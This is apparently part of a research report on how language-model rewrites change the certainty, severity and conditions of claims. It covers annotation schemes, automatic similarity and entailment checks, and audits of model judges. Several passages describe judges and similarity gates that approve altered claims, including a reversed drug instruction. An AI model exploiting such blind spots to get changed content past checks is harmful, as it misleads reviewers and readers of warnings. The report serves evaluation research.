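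Reviewers can also trust existing marks too much. Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to the annotations, and reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. One reviewer kept 79%. The same risk arises when a person checks errors marked by a model, though in the same study such checking generally improved the annotations at no extra cost.

In 2024, Lommel and colleagues were very sceptical about using models as annotators, arguing that a model that makes factual errors when writing will also miss them when checking. Almaghout and colleagues later got more encouraging results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. One of these models agreed with people about mistranslations as well as people agreed with one another. But all four were much worse at finding minor errors, which is a problem here because most of the changes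 in certainty that Belem and colleagues found in science news were slight. All four are weaker than the best current models, so newer ones may do better.

The models also had trouble giving the position of each error in the text. At least 80% of the positions didn't match the words they had quoted, so the researchers searched for the quoted words instead. Anyone using a model to mark drift should ask it for the exact words and use ordinary software to find them.

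### Schemes for simplification and summaries

Researchers who study simplified texts and summaries have their own error typologies. Simplifying and summarizing are closer to rewriting than translation is, because the source and the result are usually in the same language.

SALSA, which David Heineman and colleagues published in 2023, is a scheme for annotating simplified text. Annotators mark every edit, including good ones, and sort them into 21 types. They record whether each edit added, removed or changed information, and rate how much it helped or harmed the text. Marking good edits is useful for scoring rewrites because most changes in a rewrite are intended, and a scheme that records only errors can't show what share of a model's changes were harmful.

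FRANK, published by Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues in 2021, classifies factual errors in summaries. Its seven types include a wrong action, person or circumstance, and information that isn't in the source. It has no separate category for certainty, so annotators would probably give a change from "may leak" to "will leak" the same label as a change from "leak" to "burst".

The table shows how annotators would probably classify three changes in the pump notice.

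| Change | MQM | SALSA | FRANK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "dangerously" | Addition | Harmful insertion | Information not in the source |
| Drops "after 2,000 hours of use" | Omission | Deletion, which may be good or bad | Probably no error |
| Changes "monthly" to "at regular intervals" | Undertranslation | Substitution that loses information | Probably no error |

FRANK would miss two of the changes because it is designed for summaries, which are supposed to leave things out. Leaving things out makes sense in a summary of a news story, but not in a maintenance instruction.

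In 2022, Ashwin Devaraj and colleagues used a simpler scheme for text simplification, with three types of error: insertion, deletion and substitution. Pauli and colleagues drew on these types to add deliberate errors to their test set for style transfer. Their raters agreed well about how much content each rewrite preserved, with agreement of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. This task was easier than MQM annotation, because the raters gave each sentence one overall rating and many of the errors were obvious. Still, the result suggests that people can agree about lost content when they don't have to mark exactly where it was lost.

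None of these schemes systematically records whether a claim became stronger or weaker. The type of error doesn't show which happened, because adding a hedge weakens a claim and omitting one strengthens it. Overtranslation and undertranslation don't show it either, since a less specific claim can be broader and therefore stronger.

### A proposed scheme for rewrites

The scheme below is a proposal that adapts MQM to rewriting within one language. Nobody has tested it yet, so it is unknown how well annotators would agree when using it. For each change in a commitment, an annotator would record:

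- the words that changed, marked in the source if something is missing and in the rewrite if something is new
- the commitment affected, such as certainty, severity or a condition
- the MQM error type
- the direction of the change: stronger, weaker or neither
- whether the brief licensed the change
- the severity of the error, if the change was unlicensed

Here, "severity" can mean the commitment, which is how serious a problem the text describes, or the MQM level, which is how bad the rewriter's mistake is. A rewrite that turns a deadly hazard into a trivial one lowers the severity of the hazard described, and should get a high MQM severity rating.

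Annotators would need a definition of "stronger" for each commitment.

| Commitment | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "may leak" becomes "will leak" | "will leak" becomes "may leak" |
| Severity | "a small leak" becomes "a serious leak" | "a serious leak" becomes "a small leak" |
| Urgency | "this month" becomes "today" | "today" becomes "this month" |
| Condition | The text drops a limit, so the claim covers more cases | The text adds a limit, so the claim covers fewer cases |
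| Number | The risk is greater or the instruction stricter | The risk is smaller or the instruction looser |

Some errors make a claim wrong without making it stronger or weaker. For example, a rewrite might change "pump seal" to "pump valve."

Annotators would give a neutral rating to changes that the user's request allows, which records them without deducting points. If the user asked for more urgency, researchers could then see whether the model also described the hazard as more severe without being asked.

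MQM also lets evaluators record the root cause of an error. Comparing the two texts doesn't reveal that cause, so evaluators should leave the field blank rather than enter "register" for every dramatic adverb.

### Scoring the pump notice

The rewrite of the pump notice was, "WARNING: The pump seal may leak dangerously. Inspect it immediately and at regular intervals." Suppose this passage is part of a 200-word notice that is otherwise faithful to its source, and that the brief asked only for a safety notice.

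| Words | Error type | Commitment | Direction | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dangerously" | Addition | Severity | Stronger | Major | 5 |
| "immediately" | Addition | Urgency | Stronger | Major | 5 |
| "after 2,000 hours of use" (missing) | Omission | Condition | Stronger | Major | 5 |
| "at regular intervals" | Undertranslation | Number | Weaker | Minor | 1 |

None of these changes is licensed, so the total is 16 points and the score is 1 − 16/200 = 0.92. The notice fails badly against the sample pass mark of 0.99, which allows only two points in a text this short, although a reader who didn't know MQM might take 0.92 to mean 92% correct. With the calibration described above, the notice scores 20 out of 100.

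The same two sentences could pass in a 1,600-word manual with no other errors, because the manual would score exactly 0.99. The pump's owner would get the same false alarm, but the accurate text around it would raise the score. On their own, the two sentences would score −0.23, because they have 16 penalty points and the source has only 13 words. The negative result shows that the score isn't really the share of the text that is correct. It also shows why Lommel and colleagues advise against using the score for samples of less than about 250 words unless the sample is the whole text.

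Many companies already deal with concentrated errors by failing any text that contains even one critical error. They could also fail safety notices of any length that contain an unlicensed major change to a hazard or an instruction.

Annotators can disagree about the severity levels. An owner who reads "at regular intervals" still knows to keep checking the seal, so the error counts as minor here. But an annual check would also comply, so another annotator might call it major. The total would then be 20 points and the score 0.90. If an annotator instead marked "dangerously" as minor, thinking it only made the text more vivid, the total would be 12 points and the score 0.94.

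The heading is harder to score. The table leaves it out because the brief asked for a safety notice, which licenses adding a heading. But under the American labelling standard, "WARNING" means the hazard could kill or seriously injure someone, and the source mentions no injury. If the notice has to follow that standard, choosing "WARNING" is an unlicensed change in severity. Counting it as a major error would raise the total to 21 points and lower the score to 0.895.

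"WARNING" and "dangerously" each need correcting, because deleting "dangerously" would leave the false grade in the heading. An annotator could object that this penalises the same exaggeration twice, since both words make the leak sound more harmful. A reasonable compromise is to deduct points for each but count them as one change when measuring how often a model raises severity. If the brief doesn't mention a labelling standard, the annotator can mark the heading as neutral. Annotators need to know which rule applies before they start, or the scores will partly measure their opinions about headings.

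### Why totals can't reveal drift

Penalty points are never negative, so exaggerating a hazard and understating one both add to the same total. Suppose two models each rewrite 100 safety notices, and each makes 20 major errors about hazard severity, at most one per notice.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard made more severe | 10 | 19 |
| Hazard made less severe | 10 | 1 |
| Penalty points | 100 | 100 |
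| Net count | 0 | +18 |

The models have the same MQM score if their notices are equally long. But Model A seems to make errors in both directions, while Model B almost always exaggerates. If both directions were equally likely and the errors were independent, a split at least as lopsided as 19 to 1 would happen about one time in 25,000.

Researchers can calculate two rates for each kind of commitment. If s is the number of unlicensed changes that made it stronger, w the number that made it weaker, and n the number of such commitments in the sources, then

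Net drift = (s − w)/n

Total change = (s + w)/n

With one statement of severity in each notice, both models have a total change of 0.20, but net drift is 0 for one and +0.18 for the other. Belem and colleagues made the same distinction by reporting increases and decreases in certainty separately.

A net drift of zero could mean that Model A's errors are random, or that it makes mild sources more severe and severe sources milder. Researchers should therefore calculate the net drift separately for mild and severe sources.

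They should also keep the commitments separate. In the pump notice, severity, urgency and the condition each became stronger, while the schedule became weaker. Adding these changes together would give +2, which describes none of them and would wrongly suggest that the looser schedule partly made up for the false alarm.

### From small shifts to the whole text

Signed counts show that changes tend in one direction, but not how they affect the document as a whole. The Dutch translation scholar Kitty van Leuven-Zwart developed a method for studying that effect in 1989 and 1990, and used it to compare Spanish-language fiction with Dutch translations.

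She began by dividing passages into short units of meaning and matching each unit of the source with its translation. For each pair, she identified what the two units had in common, then asked what each of them added to it. Suppose the source says "monthly". The results would look roughly like this:

| Rewrite | What the two have in common | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|
| "every month" | The whole meaning | None |
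| "at regular intervals" | Regular checks | Modulation: only one of the two adds a detail |
| "weekly" | Regular checks | Modification: each adds a different detail |
| Nothing | Nothing | Mutation: the unit has disappeared |

Mutation also covers units that the translator added or changed beyond recognition. She divided modulation into translations that were more specific than the source and those that were more general. Her categories therefore show whether a shift made the text more or less specific, but, as with overtranslation, specificity isn't the same as strength.

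She then looked for patterns in the shifts and asked how they affected the characters, the events and the narrator's attitude. In her view, small shifts change the text as a whole only if they are frequent and consistent enough. For example, a translator who drops "perhaps" throughout a novel, and not just once, may turn a narrator who doubts her own memory into one who is sure of it.

A similar thing could happen in a manual with 20 maintenance checks, only one of them urgent. If a model adds "immediately" to the other 19, each addition is a major error, lowering the score by 95 points in total. Together, the additions also make the urgent check look like all the others, which no single addition does. Annotators who mark one sentence at a time could record every error and still miss this.

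MQM partly accounts for how errors accumulate. Lommel and colleagues found that people tolerate fewer errors per page as a text gets longer, because each error makes readers more alert to the next. One large buyer of translations would fail a single page for one major mistranslation, and seven pages for three or four. MQM 2.0 therefore includes a non-linear scoring model for long texts, but the model treats 19 unrelated mistakes the same as 19 false demands for immediate action.

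Van Leuven-Zwart's full method has 37 subcategories, which makes it too laborious for large studies, and two analysts may disagree about what a pair of units has in common. Researchers could use only her second step, grouping the marked changes by commitment and direction and then rereading the whole document with those patterns in mind. Her requirement that shifts be frequent makes less sense for safety notices than for novels, because a single sentence that has lost its condition may lead the owner of a new pump to replace a good seal.

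## Which automatic checks notice a changed commitment?

Marking errors by hand with a scheme like MQM is slow, so researchers who study thousands of rewrites usually use software to check whether the meaning changed. The most common checks measure how similar two texts are, but are poor at detecting a changed commitment. Checks that compare individual claims are better suited. Model judges can also do well, but in the most direct test so far they approved many changed claims until their instructions listed what to look for.

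### Word overlap

The simplest check counts shared words. One version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. BLEU, a more elaborate measure from machine translation, counts matching sequences of words. The table shows the Jaccard index for three constructed rewrites of "The pump seal may leak after 2,000 hours of use."

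| Rewrite | Overlap | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "The pump seal will leak after 2,000 hours of use." | 0.82 | More certain |
| "The pump seal may leak after 200 hours of use." | 0.82 | Wrong number |
| "Once it has run for 2,000 hours, the pump could develop a leaky seal." | 0.26 | Unchanged |

The two wrong versions score far higher than the faithful one. This is a general problem, because changing one word can reverse a statement, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured an average overlap of about 0.72 between instructions and their reversals, but only 0.06 between instructions and faithful paraphrases. Pauli and colleagues built a test set from heavily restyled texts and deliberate errors. On that set, BLEU had a correlation of −0.17 with human ratings of content preservation, so higher scores went with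 slightly worse preservation.

The list of differing words is more useful than the score. Ordinary software can report that "2,000" or "may" is missing from a rewrite, and a person can then decide whether the omission matters.

### Embedding similarity

Embeddings should solve this problem, since they place texts with similar content close together even when the words differ. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

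cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

In practice, the score still depends heavily on wording. Frias tested a program that was supposed to block rewrites that changed an instruction. It blocked any rewrite whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. One original instruction was to withhold the study drug from participants who report chest tightness, and the altered version was to administer it. The pair scored 0.96, so the program approved the altered version. It also approved the other 55 altered instructions, all of which scored at least 0.83.

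A stricter cut-off would not have helped much, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. In one of the two test sets, every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" scored higher than every faithful rewrite. Changes to quantities were almost as hard to detect. A pump notice that changed "may leak" to "will leak", or 2,000 hours to 200, would probably pass.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example with a different embedding model. Two sentences about research grants differed only in whether funding "may be" or "may very well be" available, and had a similarity score of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

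Some embedding models do better. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two models rated the paraphrase as more similar to the original in 79% to 90% of comparisons (guessing would give 50%). But the best similarity cut-off depended on how much of the wording had changed, so no single cut-off worked well for all rewrites. These percentages are rough because the test sets were small and labelled by a single annotator.

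### One embedding model, two conclusions

Van Nuenen and Abdulhai and colleagues both used MiniLM, a small embedding model, and reached opposite conclusions about whether rewriting changes meaning.

Van Nuenen measured the similarity between personal stories and their rewrites. It averaged 0.84 for Gemini, 0.85 for Claude and 0.90 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen concluded that the models had mainly changed form, not content. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted how far each revision moved a student essay. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in one direction. Abdulhai and colleagues interpreted these shifts as a change in meaning.

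Both descriptions could be true of the same rewrites, because they use different comparisons. Almost any retelling of a story is closer to the original than an unrelated story is. Comparing a rewrite with a student's own light revision is a much stricter test.

A rewrite can score high on similarity even if its embedding has moved considerably. If two embeddings have length 1 and similarity s, the distance between them is √(2(1 − s)). That distance is 0.55 for a similarity of 0.85, and 1.25 for a similarity of 0.22, which is typical of two unrelated texts. A rewrite that scores 0.85 has therefore moved 44% of the typical distance between unrelated texts. If most rewrites move that far in the same direction, the shift will be obvious on a plot, although each rewrite is still fairly close to its source.

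The studies also used different texts, models and prompts, so the essays may really have changed more than the stories did. But MiniLM can't show whether commitments changed in the essays or the stories. The average could be 0.85 even if some claims were reversed, and the essays' common direction could come from their more formal wording. The altered conclusions that Abdulhai and colleagues quote are better evidence of changed meaning than the plot is.

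### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. "The seal may leak" doesn't support "The seal will leak", so a good entailment model would catch that change. It should also catch an added "dangerously". But it would miss a change from "Check it monthly" to "Check it at regular intervals", because a monthly check is regular.

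Running the test in both directions catches this too, and can show whether a claim became stronger or weaker. An ideal model would give these answers:

| Change | Does the source support the rewrite? | Does the rewrite support the source? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may leak" to "will leak" | No | Yes | Stronger |
| "will leak" to "may leak" | Yes | No | Weaker |
| "monthly" to "at regular intervals" | Yes | No | Weaker |
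| "monthly" to "every Monday" | No | Yes | Stronger |

The test can mislead when a rewrite drops a condition. "The seal may leak after 2,000 hours of use" arguably supports "The seal may leak", so the test would record the shorter sentence as a weaker claim. But the owner of a new pump would read it as a broader warning.

Real entailment models are less dependable. Frias tried one on the altered instructions, and it ranked altered and faithful versions correctly in 83% of comparisons on one test set but only 53% on another, written in a different session. The second set had only 30 altered instructions and 10 faithful ones, but the drop suggests that a check that works on its developers' own examples may fail on others.

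Factual-consistency checks, which measure whether a source supports a summary, often use entailment models. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six of these checks for false alarms. GPT-4o edited summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing, simplifying and replacing words with synonyms. A reliable check would give the edited and original summaries the same score.

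None of the six checks was fully stable. Scores from both versions of SummaC, which is based on entailment, changed moderately when GPT-4o shortened a summary or expressed the same claim with a negation. Scores from MiniCheck, a model trained to verify individual sentences, changed least overall, but it also had trouble with negations, especially in legal texts. Rewriting "Keep the valve closed" as "Do not open the valve" might therefore cause a false alarm.

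The scores also depended on the type of text. With the most context, MiniCheck's scores averaged 0.60 for unedited summaries of court judgments but 0.19 for those of stories, so a cut-off chosen for one register may be useless in another. Mujahid and colleagues had no human ratings to confirm that every edit preserved the meaning, and their documents were much longer than a safety notice.

### Questions and claims

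Another approach is to ask the same questions about both texts and compare the answers. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) does this for people who can't read the language of a translation. A language model lists the facts in the source, and an entailment model removes any that contradict it. Another language model writes questions about the remaining facts. It answers them from the source, then from the translation after software has translated it back into the source language. Rewrites within one language wouldn't need translating back.

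For the pump notice, a model might generate the questions "When may the seal leak?" and "How often should it be checked?" The answers in the source are "after 2,000 hours of use" and "monthly". A rewrite that omitted the 2,000-hour condition would leave the first question unanswered, and one that replaced "monthly" with "at regular intervals" would change the answer to the second.

Questions based only on the source can't reveal an added "dangerously" or "immediately", so the model must also write questions based on the rewrite. The questions need to cover certainty too, since the answer to "What may leak?" is "the seal" whether the seal may leak or will leak.

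Ki and colleagues tested their method on COVID-19 translations with planted errors. The average word overlap between answers was 0.82 when the error was a misspelling and 0.50 when it changed the meaning of a word or phrase. But they classified a change from "small" to "very small" as minor. In a warning, that change may lead people to ignore a risk they would otherwise have taken seriously.

Claim-by-claim comparison splits both texts into short claims and looks for a match for each one in the other text, without using questions. Checking the source's claims against the rewrite finds omissions, and checking the rewrite's claims against the source finds additions. For the pump notice, this could catch every change: the lost condition, the vaguer schedule and the two added words.

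The weak point of this check is splitting the text into claims, because the model that extracts them is rewriting the text and can turn "may leak after 2,000 hours" into "The seal leaks" before any comparison. Having the model copy the exact words of each claim makes this less likely. As with MQM totals, an average can hide a serious error, so reporting each mismatch separately is safer.

### Kaliutau's audit of model judges

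A model judge can read both texts and explain its verdict. Llama 3 did well on Pauli and colleagues' test set, and Belem and colleagues' judge compared certainty about as well as an ordinary reader. But Belem and colleagues asked their judge one narrow question. Researchers often ask more broadly whether a rewrite preserves the meaning, and a judge can then approve a text that keeps the main message but changes a commitment.

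Kaliutau (*Same Change, Different Meaning*, 2026) tested this in November 2026, starting with 80 short passages that each contained one planted change. Forty changes affected modality (words such as "may" and "will"), 29 affected frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 affected precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent").

Four models judged each planted change under three conditions:

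- **Bare:** the passage was otherwise unchanged.
- **Rewrite:** Gemma 4 31B reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence word for word.
- **Checklist:** the judge saw the same rewrite, with instructions to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and whether something was possible or necessary.

Under the checklist, the judge also had to reject a text whose certainty had changed, even if the overall message was the same. Every altered passage should have failed in all three conditions. The table shows how many altered passages the judges approved, out of the usable responses.

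| Judge | Bare | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

For passages with usable responses in both conditions, rewriting the surrounding text raised DeepSeek's false approvals by 60.0 percentage points, Gemma's by 35.1, Qwen's by 34.2 and GLM's by 23.3. The checklist reduced false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. No judge rejected a change in the rewritten text that it had approved when the surrounding text was left alone.

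Some judges mentioned the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek rejected the change from "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake familiarity for understanding" on its own, but approved the same sentence in the rewritten passage, calling the difference a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the passage and cited that change. DeepSeek had already noticed the change without the checklist, so in this case the checklist seems to have corrected its standard for what counts as the same meaning. None of Gemma's explanations for its 61 false approvals contained both the original and the altered word, so it may often have missed the change.

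The experiment is limited by its reliance on one annotator to select the changes and one model, Gemma, to write all the rewrites. Gemma was also the most lenient judge, but it was just as lenient with bare changes, relative to the other judges, so it wasn't simply favouring its own writing. Of the 960 planned responses, 36 were missing or unusable. Only three of the eight comparisons met Kaliutau's preset standards for complete data and correct control answers, although every effect would keep the same direction whatever the missing responses had been.

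Of 24 rewrites reviewed, 20 had a possible shift in meaning besides the planted change. These extra shifts should have made the judges more likely to reject a passage, so they don't readily explain the rise in approvals. But some of the new wording may have softened the planted change. For example, one rewrite followed "always" with an explicit exception. The extra shifts also make the checklist's success harder to interpret, since a judge could have rejected a passage because of one of them.

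It is also unclear how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. The only texts the judges were supposed to approve were originals with a heading added, and GLM with the checklist still rejected 8 of 77. None of the four models is among the strongest now available. The checklist also doesn't mention severity or urgency, which matter most in warnings.

### How reliable are model judges?

High agreement with people can be misleading. If 90% of rewrites are faithful, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect human annotator 90% of the time without catching a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

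κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the judge and the annotator agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. The judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgments in total. On the most widely used benchmark, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. A judge's rank could change a lot between benchmarks, as with Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked 5th on one and 20th on another. A judge that is good at comparing chatbot answers may therefore be poor at comparing warnings.

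Repeating a question is not enough to test a judge. When Norman and colleagues repeated their questions, two of the judges gave almost identical verdicts but clearly favoured one position. In one case, the answer in that position won about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared in both positions. Swapping the texts, as Belem and colleagues did, exposes this bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges often choose a winner even when their own separate scores for the two texts are nearly the same, so researchers who measure drift should allow "no difference" as a verdict.

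### Experiments that assume only the style changed

Many experiments use a model to rewrite texts in a new style, then attribute any difference in the results to the style. Suppose researchers want to know whether people take formal warnings more seriously. If the model changes "may leak" to "will leak" while making the warnings formal, readers may worry more because of the added certainty rather than the formal style. Passing a similarity check or a simple model judge doesn't rule out such a change. Kaliutau points to a 2026 study of style manipulation that relied on GPT-5 ratings and MiniLM similarity to confirm that the meaning survived.

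Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a partial solution while studying what reward models prefer. To measure the effect of positive sentiment, they had a model rewrite negative texts as positive. The model also corrected typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixed the two effects. They had the model rewrite the positive version as negative again, then compared the two rewrites. Both had corrected typos, so that effect cancelled out.

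This works only if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, but the register hypothesis predicts that they do. A model might add urgency when turning an email into a safety notice, then remove it when turning the notice back into an email. The two versions would still differ in both style and urgency, so rewriting twice would not separate the change in urgency from the change in style.

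### A practical combination

No single check is reliable enough on its own, but each can cover some of the others' weaknesses. Nobody has tested the following combination as a whole:

1. Ordinary software lists the numbers, units, dates and negations that appear in only one of the texts, along with words such as "may", "must", "all" and "immediately".
2. A model copies each commitment from the source next to the matching words in the rewrite, and lists anything new in the rewrite.
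3. A model judge marks each commitment as stronger, weaker, different or unchanged, using a checklist that includes severity and urgency.
4. People review the changes that the first three steps flag, plus a random sample of rewrites with no flags.

The random sample in the last step is essential because reviewing only flagged rewrites cannot show what the checks missed. Embedding similarity still helps catch gross failures, such as a rewrite about the wrong product.

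Before using the checks, researchers should test them on planted changes of every kind they want to detect, both as the only edit to a text and as part of a full rewrite. They should also run the checks on faithful paraphrases with very different wording to measure false alarms.

Even a good judge's count of changed rewrites needs correcting. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. If f is the share of rewrites that the judge flags, c the share of changed rewrites that it catches and a the share of faithful ones that it flags by mistake, then

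true rate = (f − a) / (c − a)

Suppose a judge flags 30% of rewrites, catching 90% of those that changed the meaning and wrongly flagging 20% of the faithful ones. The estimated share of rewrites that changed the meaning is then (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 14%, less than half the share the judge flagged.

People have to label some rewrites to estimate c and a. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, but the estimated rate in that case is zero. In the example above, labels for 100 changed and 100 faithful rewrites would give an interval from about 2% to 24%. Labelling 200 randomly chosen rewrites and ignoring the judge would give a narrower interval, from about 9% to 19%. With a judge this inaccurate, it is therefore better to start from the human labels.

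The judge can still improve that estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the formula above with a method called PPI++, which starts with the rate in the human sample and adjusts it according to how often the judge flags the remaining rewrites. In this example, PPI++ would reduce the margin of error from about 5 points to about 4.

Researchers who compare registers need a separate human-labeled sample for each one. Suppose 14% of paraphrases and 14% of safety notices contain a changed commitment, and the judge catches 90% of them in each group. If it wrongly flags 10% of the faithful paraphrases but 20% of the faithful notices, it will flag about 21% of all paraphrases and 30% of notices. The notices would seem to change commitments more often, although the true rates are equal. In Fiedler's case study of biology questions, using one set of error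 rates for two models made the more accurate model look reliably worse.

A first study could reasonably use a human-labelled sample of 200 randomly chosen rewrites per register. Two people would label each rewrite independently and settle disagreements by a rule agreed in advance. If the true rate of changed commitments were 14%, each sample would contain only about 28 rewrites with a change. That is enough to estimate the overall rate roughly, but too few to measure how well the judge detects each kind of change, so the study would still need the planted changes.

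## What experiment would show that register causes the change?

To isolate the effect of register, researchers could have models rewrite the same texts under several sets of instructions that differ only in the kind of text they ask for. Nobody has run this experiment. It would combine methods from existing studies and focus on how alarming warnings sound, where there is the least evidence.

Belem and colleagues came closest to such an experiment when they compared paraphrases and news versions of the same scientific findings. But they tested only one new genre, so they couldn't show whether a different genre would have changed the findings in a different way. They also left a matched comparison with human writers to future research.

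### Five briefs for each source

The sources would be short messages in which engineers tell colleagues about a fault or hazard. Each model would rewrite every source under five briefs.

| Brief | Request | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Copyedit | Correct the errors only | How much the scores vary when the text hardly changes |
| Paraphrase | New wording, same kind of text | The effect of rewriting in itself |
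| Neutral notice | A plain notice for users | The effect of addressing the public in a new genre |
| Safety warning | A warning for users | The effect of a genre with conventions for alarm |
| News report | A short news story | Whether another public genre has a different effect |

Comparing the neutral notice with the safety warning is especially useful because both address the same readers in a similar format. If only the warnings exaggerate the hazard, writing for the public can't be the reason.

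Before running any model, the researchers would list the commitments in each source. To avoid the mismatch between prompts in Belem and colleagues' radiology experiment, every brief would end with the same sentence, telling the model to keep the facts, numbers and conditions, and the degree of certainty, severity and urgency. This instruction will probably reduce drift, so a second run without it would show what ordinary users get.

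The briefs should also state the same purpose, such as "This text will tell owners about the problem", because a stated purpose can change a rewrite by itself, as Liao and colleagues found with peer review. The word "warning" still suggests its own purpose, and the experiment can't remove that completely.

Each brief needs several wordings, in case one phrase produces the result. A model's rewrites also vary from one attempt to the next. When van Nuenen had models rewrite 50 stories three times each, most style markers were very consistent, but the frequency of connecting words was less so. Repeating a subset of the rewrites would show how much the level of alarm varies.

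### Mild and alarming sources

The experiment also needs sources that are more alarming than the average warning. A pull toward the typical warning and general exaggeration would both make mild sources more alarming, so we couldn't distinguish the two by testing only mild sources.

| Explanation | Mild source rewritten as a warning | Alarming source rewritten as a warning | Other briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
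| Pull to the genre norm | More alarming | Less alarming | Each brief pulls toward the norm of its own genre |
| General escalation | More alarming | More alarming | Alarm rises under these too |
| Common model style | Moves toward the model's usual level | Moves toward the same level | Similar results under every brief |
| "Warning" taken as a request for alarm | More alarming | More alarming | Little or no increase |

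In the last case, the warning brief would still have caused the change, but the model would not be moving texts toward the average warning. It might instead have learned that warnings should sound more serious than the messages they are based on.

A common style could also make mild sources more alarming and alarming ones less so, if the model's usual level lies between them. Only the other briefs would distinguish this from a pull toward the norm for warnings. Suppose raters score alarm from 0 to 10, and real neutral notices average 3 while real warnings average 5. If the model is pulled toward the genre norm, a source that scores 4 should become less alarming when rewritten as a notice and more alarming when rewritten as a warning. Neither general escalation nor a common style would move the same source in opposite directions.

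Researchers could also change the norm by showing the model three sample warnings before each source, using calm samples for some rewrites and alarming samples about the same hazards for others. If the rewrites were more alarming after the alarming samples than after the calm ones, that would be strong evidence that the model adjusts alarm to whatever seems typical. It wouldn't show which norm the model had learned in training, so researchers would still need the five briefs.

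### Measuring overshoot

A simple measure compares how far the rewrite moved with how far the source was from the genre average:

Overshoot ratio = (rewrite − source) / (genre average − source)

Suppose the source scores 3 for alarm, the genre averages 5 and the rewrite scores 6.5. The ratio is (6.5 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 1.75, so the rewrite moved 75% further than it needed to reach the average. A ratio of 0 means no change, 1 means the rewrite matches the average, and a negative ratio means it moved away from it.

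The ratio also works for alarming sources. If one falls from 8 to 4, the ratio is (4 − 8)/(5 − 8), or about 1.33. If it rises from 8 to 9, the ratio is about −0.33. A model that exaggerates everything would therefore have positive ratios for mild sources and negative ones for alarming sources.

The best ratio depends on what the score measures. For sentence length or formality, a ratio near 1 may mean the model followed the brief. For the severity of a hazard, the right ratio is 0, because a small leak doesn't become more dangerous when somebody writes a warning about it. A model with a ratio of 1 for severity would describe every hazard as an average one.

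### When the ratio fails

The ratio becomes unstable when the source is close to the genre average. Suppose the average is 5 and a rewrite scores 5.4. If the source scored 4.9, the ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5. If it scored 5.1, the ratio is 0.3/(−0.1), or −3. The two sources are almost identical, but one result looks like a huge overshoot and the other like a large move away from the genre. If the source scored exactly 5, the ratio would be undefined. A few sources near the genre average can dominate a study's mean ratio.

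Regression avoids this by fitting one line to all the sources:

rewrite = a + b × source

Here b is the number of points by which the rewrite's score rises for each extra point in the source. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, used this method to study what happens when models repeatedly rewrite one another's texts. They defined the strength of the pull as 1 − b. If b is 1, the model preserves the differences between sources and there is no pull. If b is 0, rewrites get the same average score whatever the source. The texts are pulled toward a score of a/(1 − b), which rewriting would leave unchanged.

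These invented results show how the patterns differ when the genre average is 5.

| Pattern | a | b | A source of 3 becomes | A source of 8 becomes | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull to the genre average | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Pull past the average | 5.9 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| General escalation | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.5 | None |

In the second row, the model raises the mild source well past the average but barely lowers the alarming one. The pull is as strong as in the first row, so researchers also need the resting point to detect overshoot. They would fit a separate line for each brief. The resting points should be similar under every brief if the model is applying a common style, but if it is pulled toward genre norms, each should be near the average of human texts in that genre and so differ between briefs.

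The regression and the ratio are closely related. Stroke researchers have a similar problem when they measure how much lost ability patients recover. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that the slope of recovery against lost ability and the slope of the final score against the starting score always add up to 1. For rewriting, 1 − b therefore estimates how much further a text moves for each extra point of distance from the genre average. Unlike the ratio, the regression doesn't require dividing by tiny distances.

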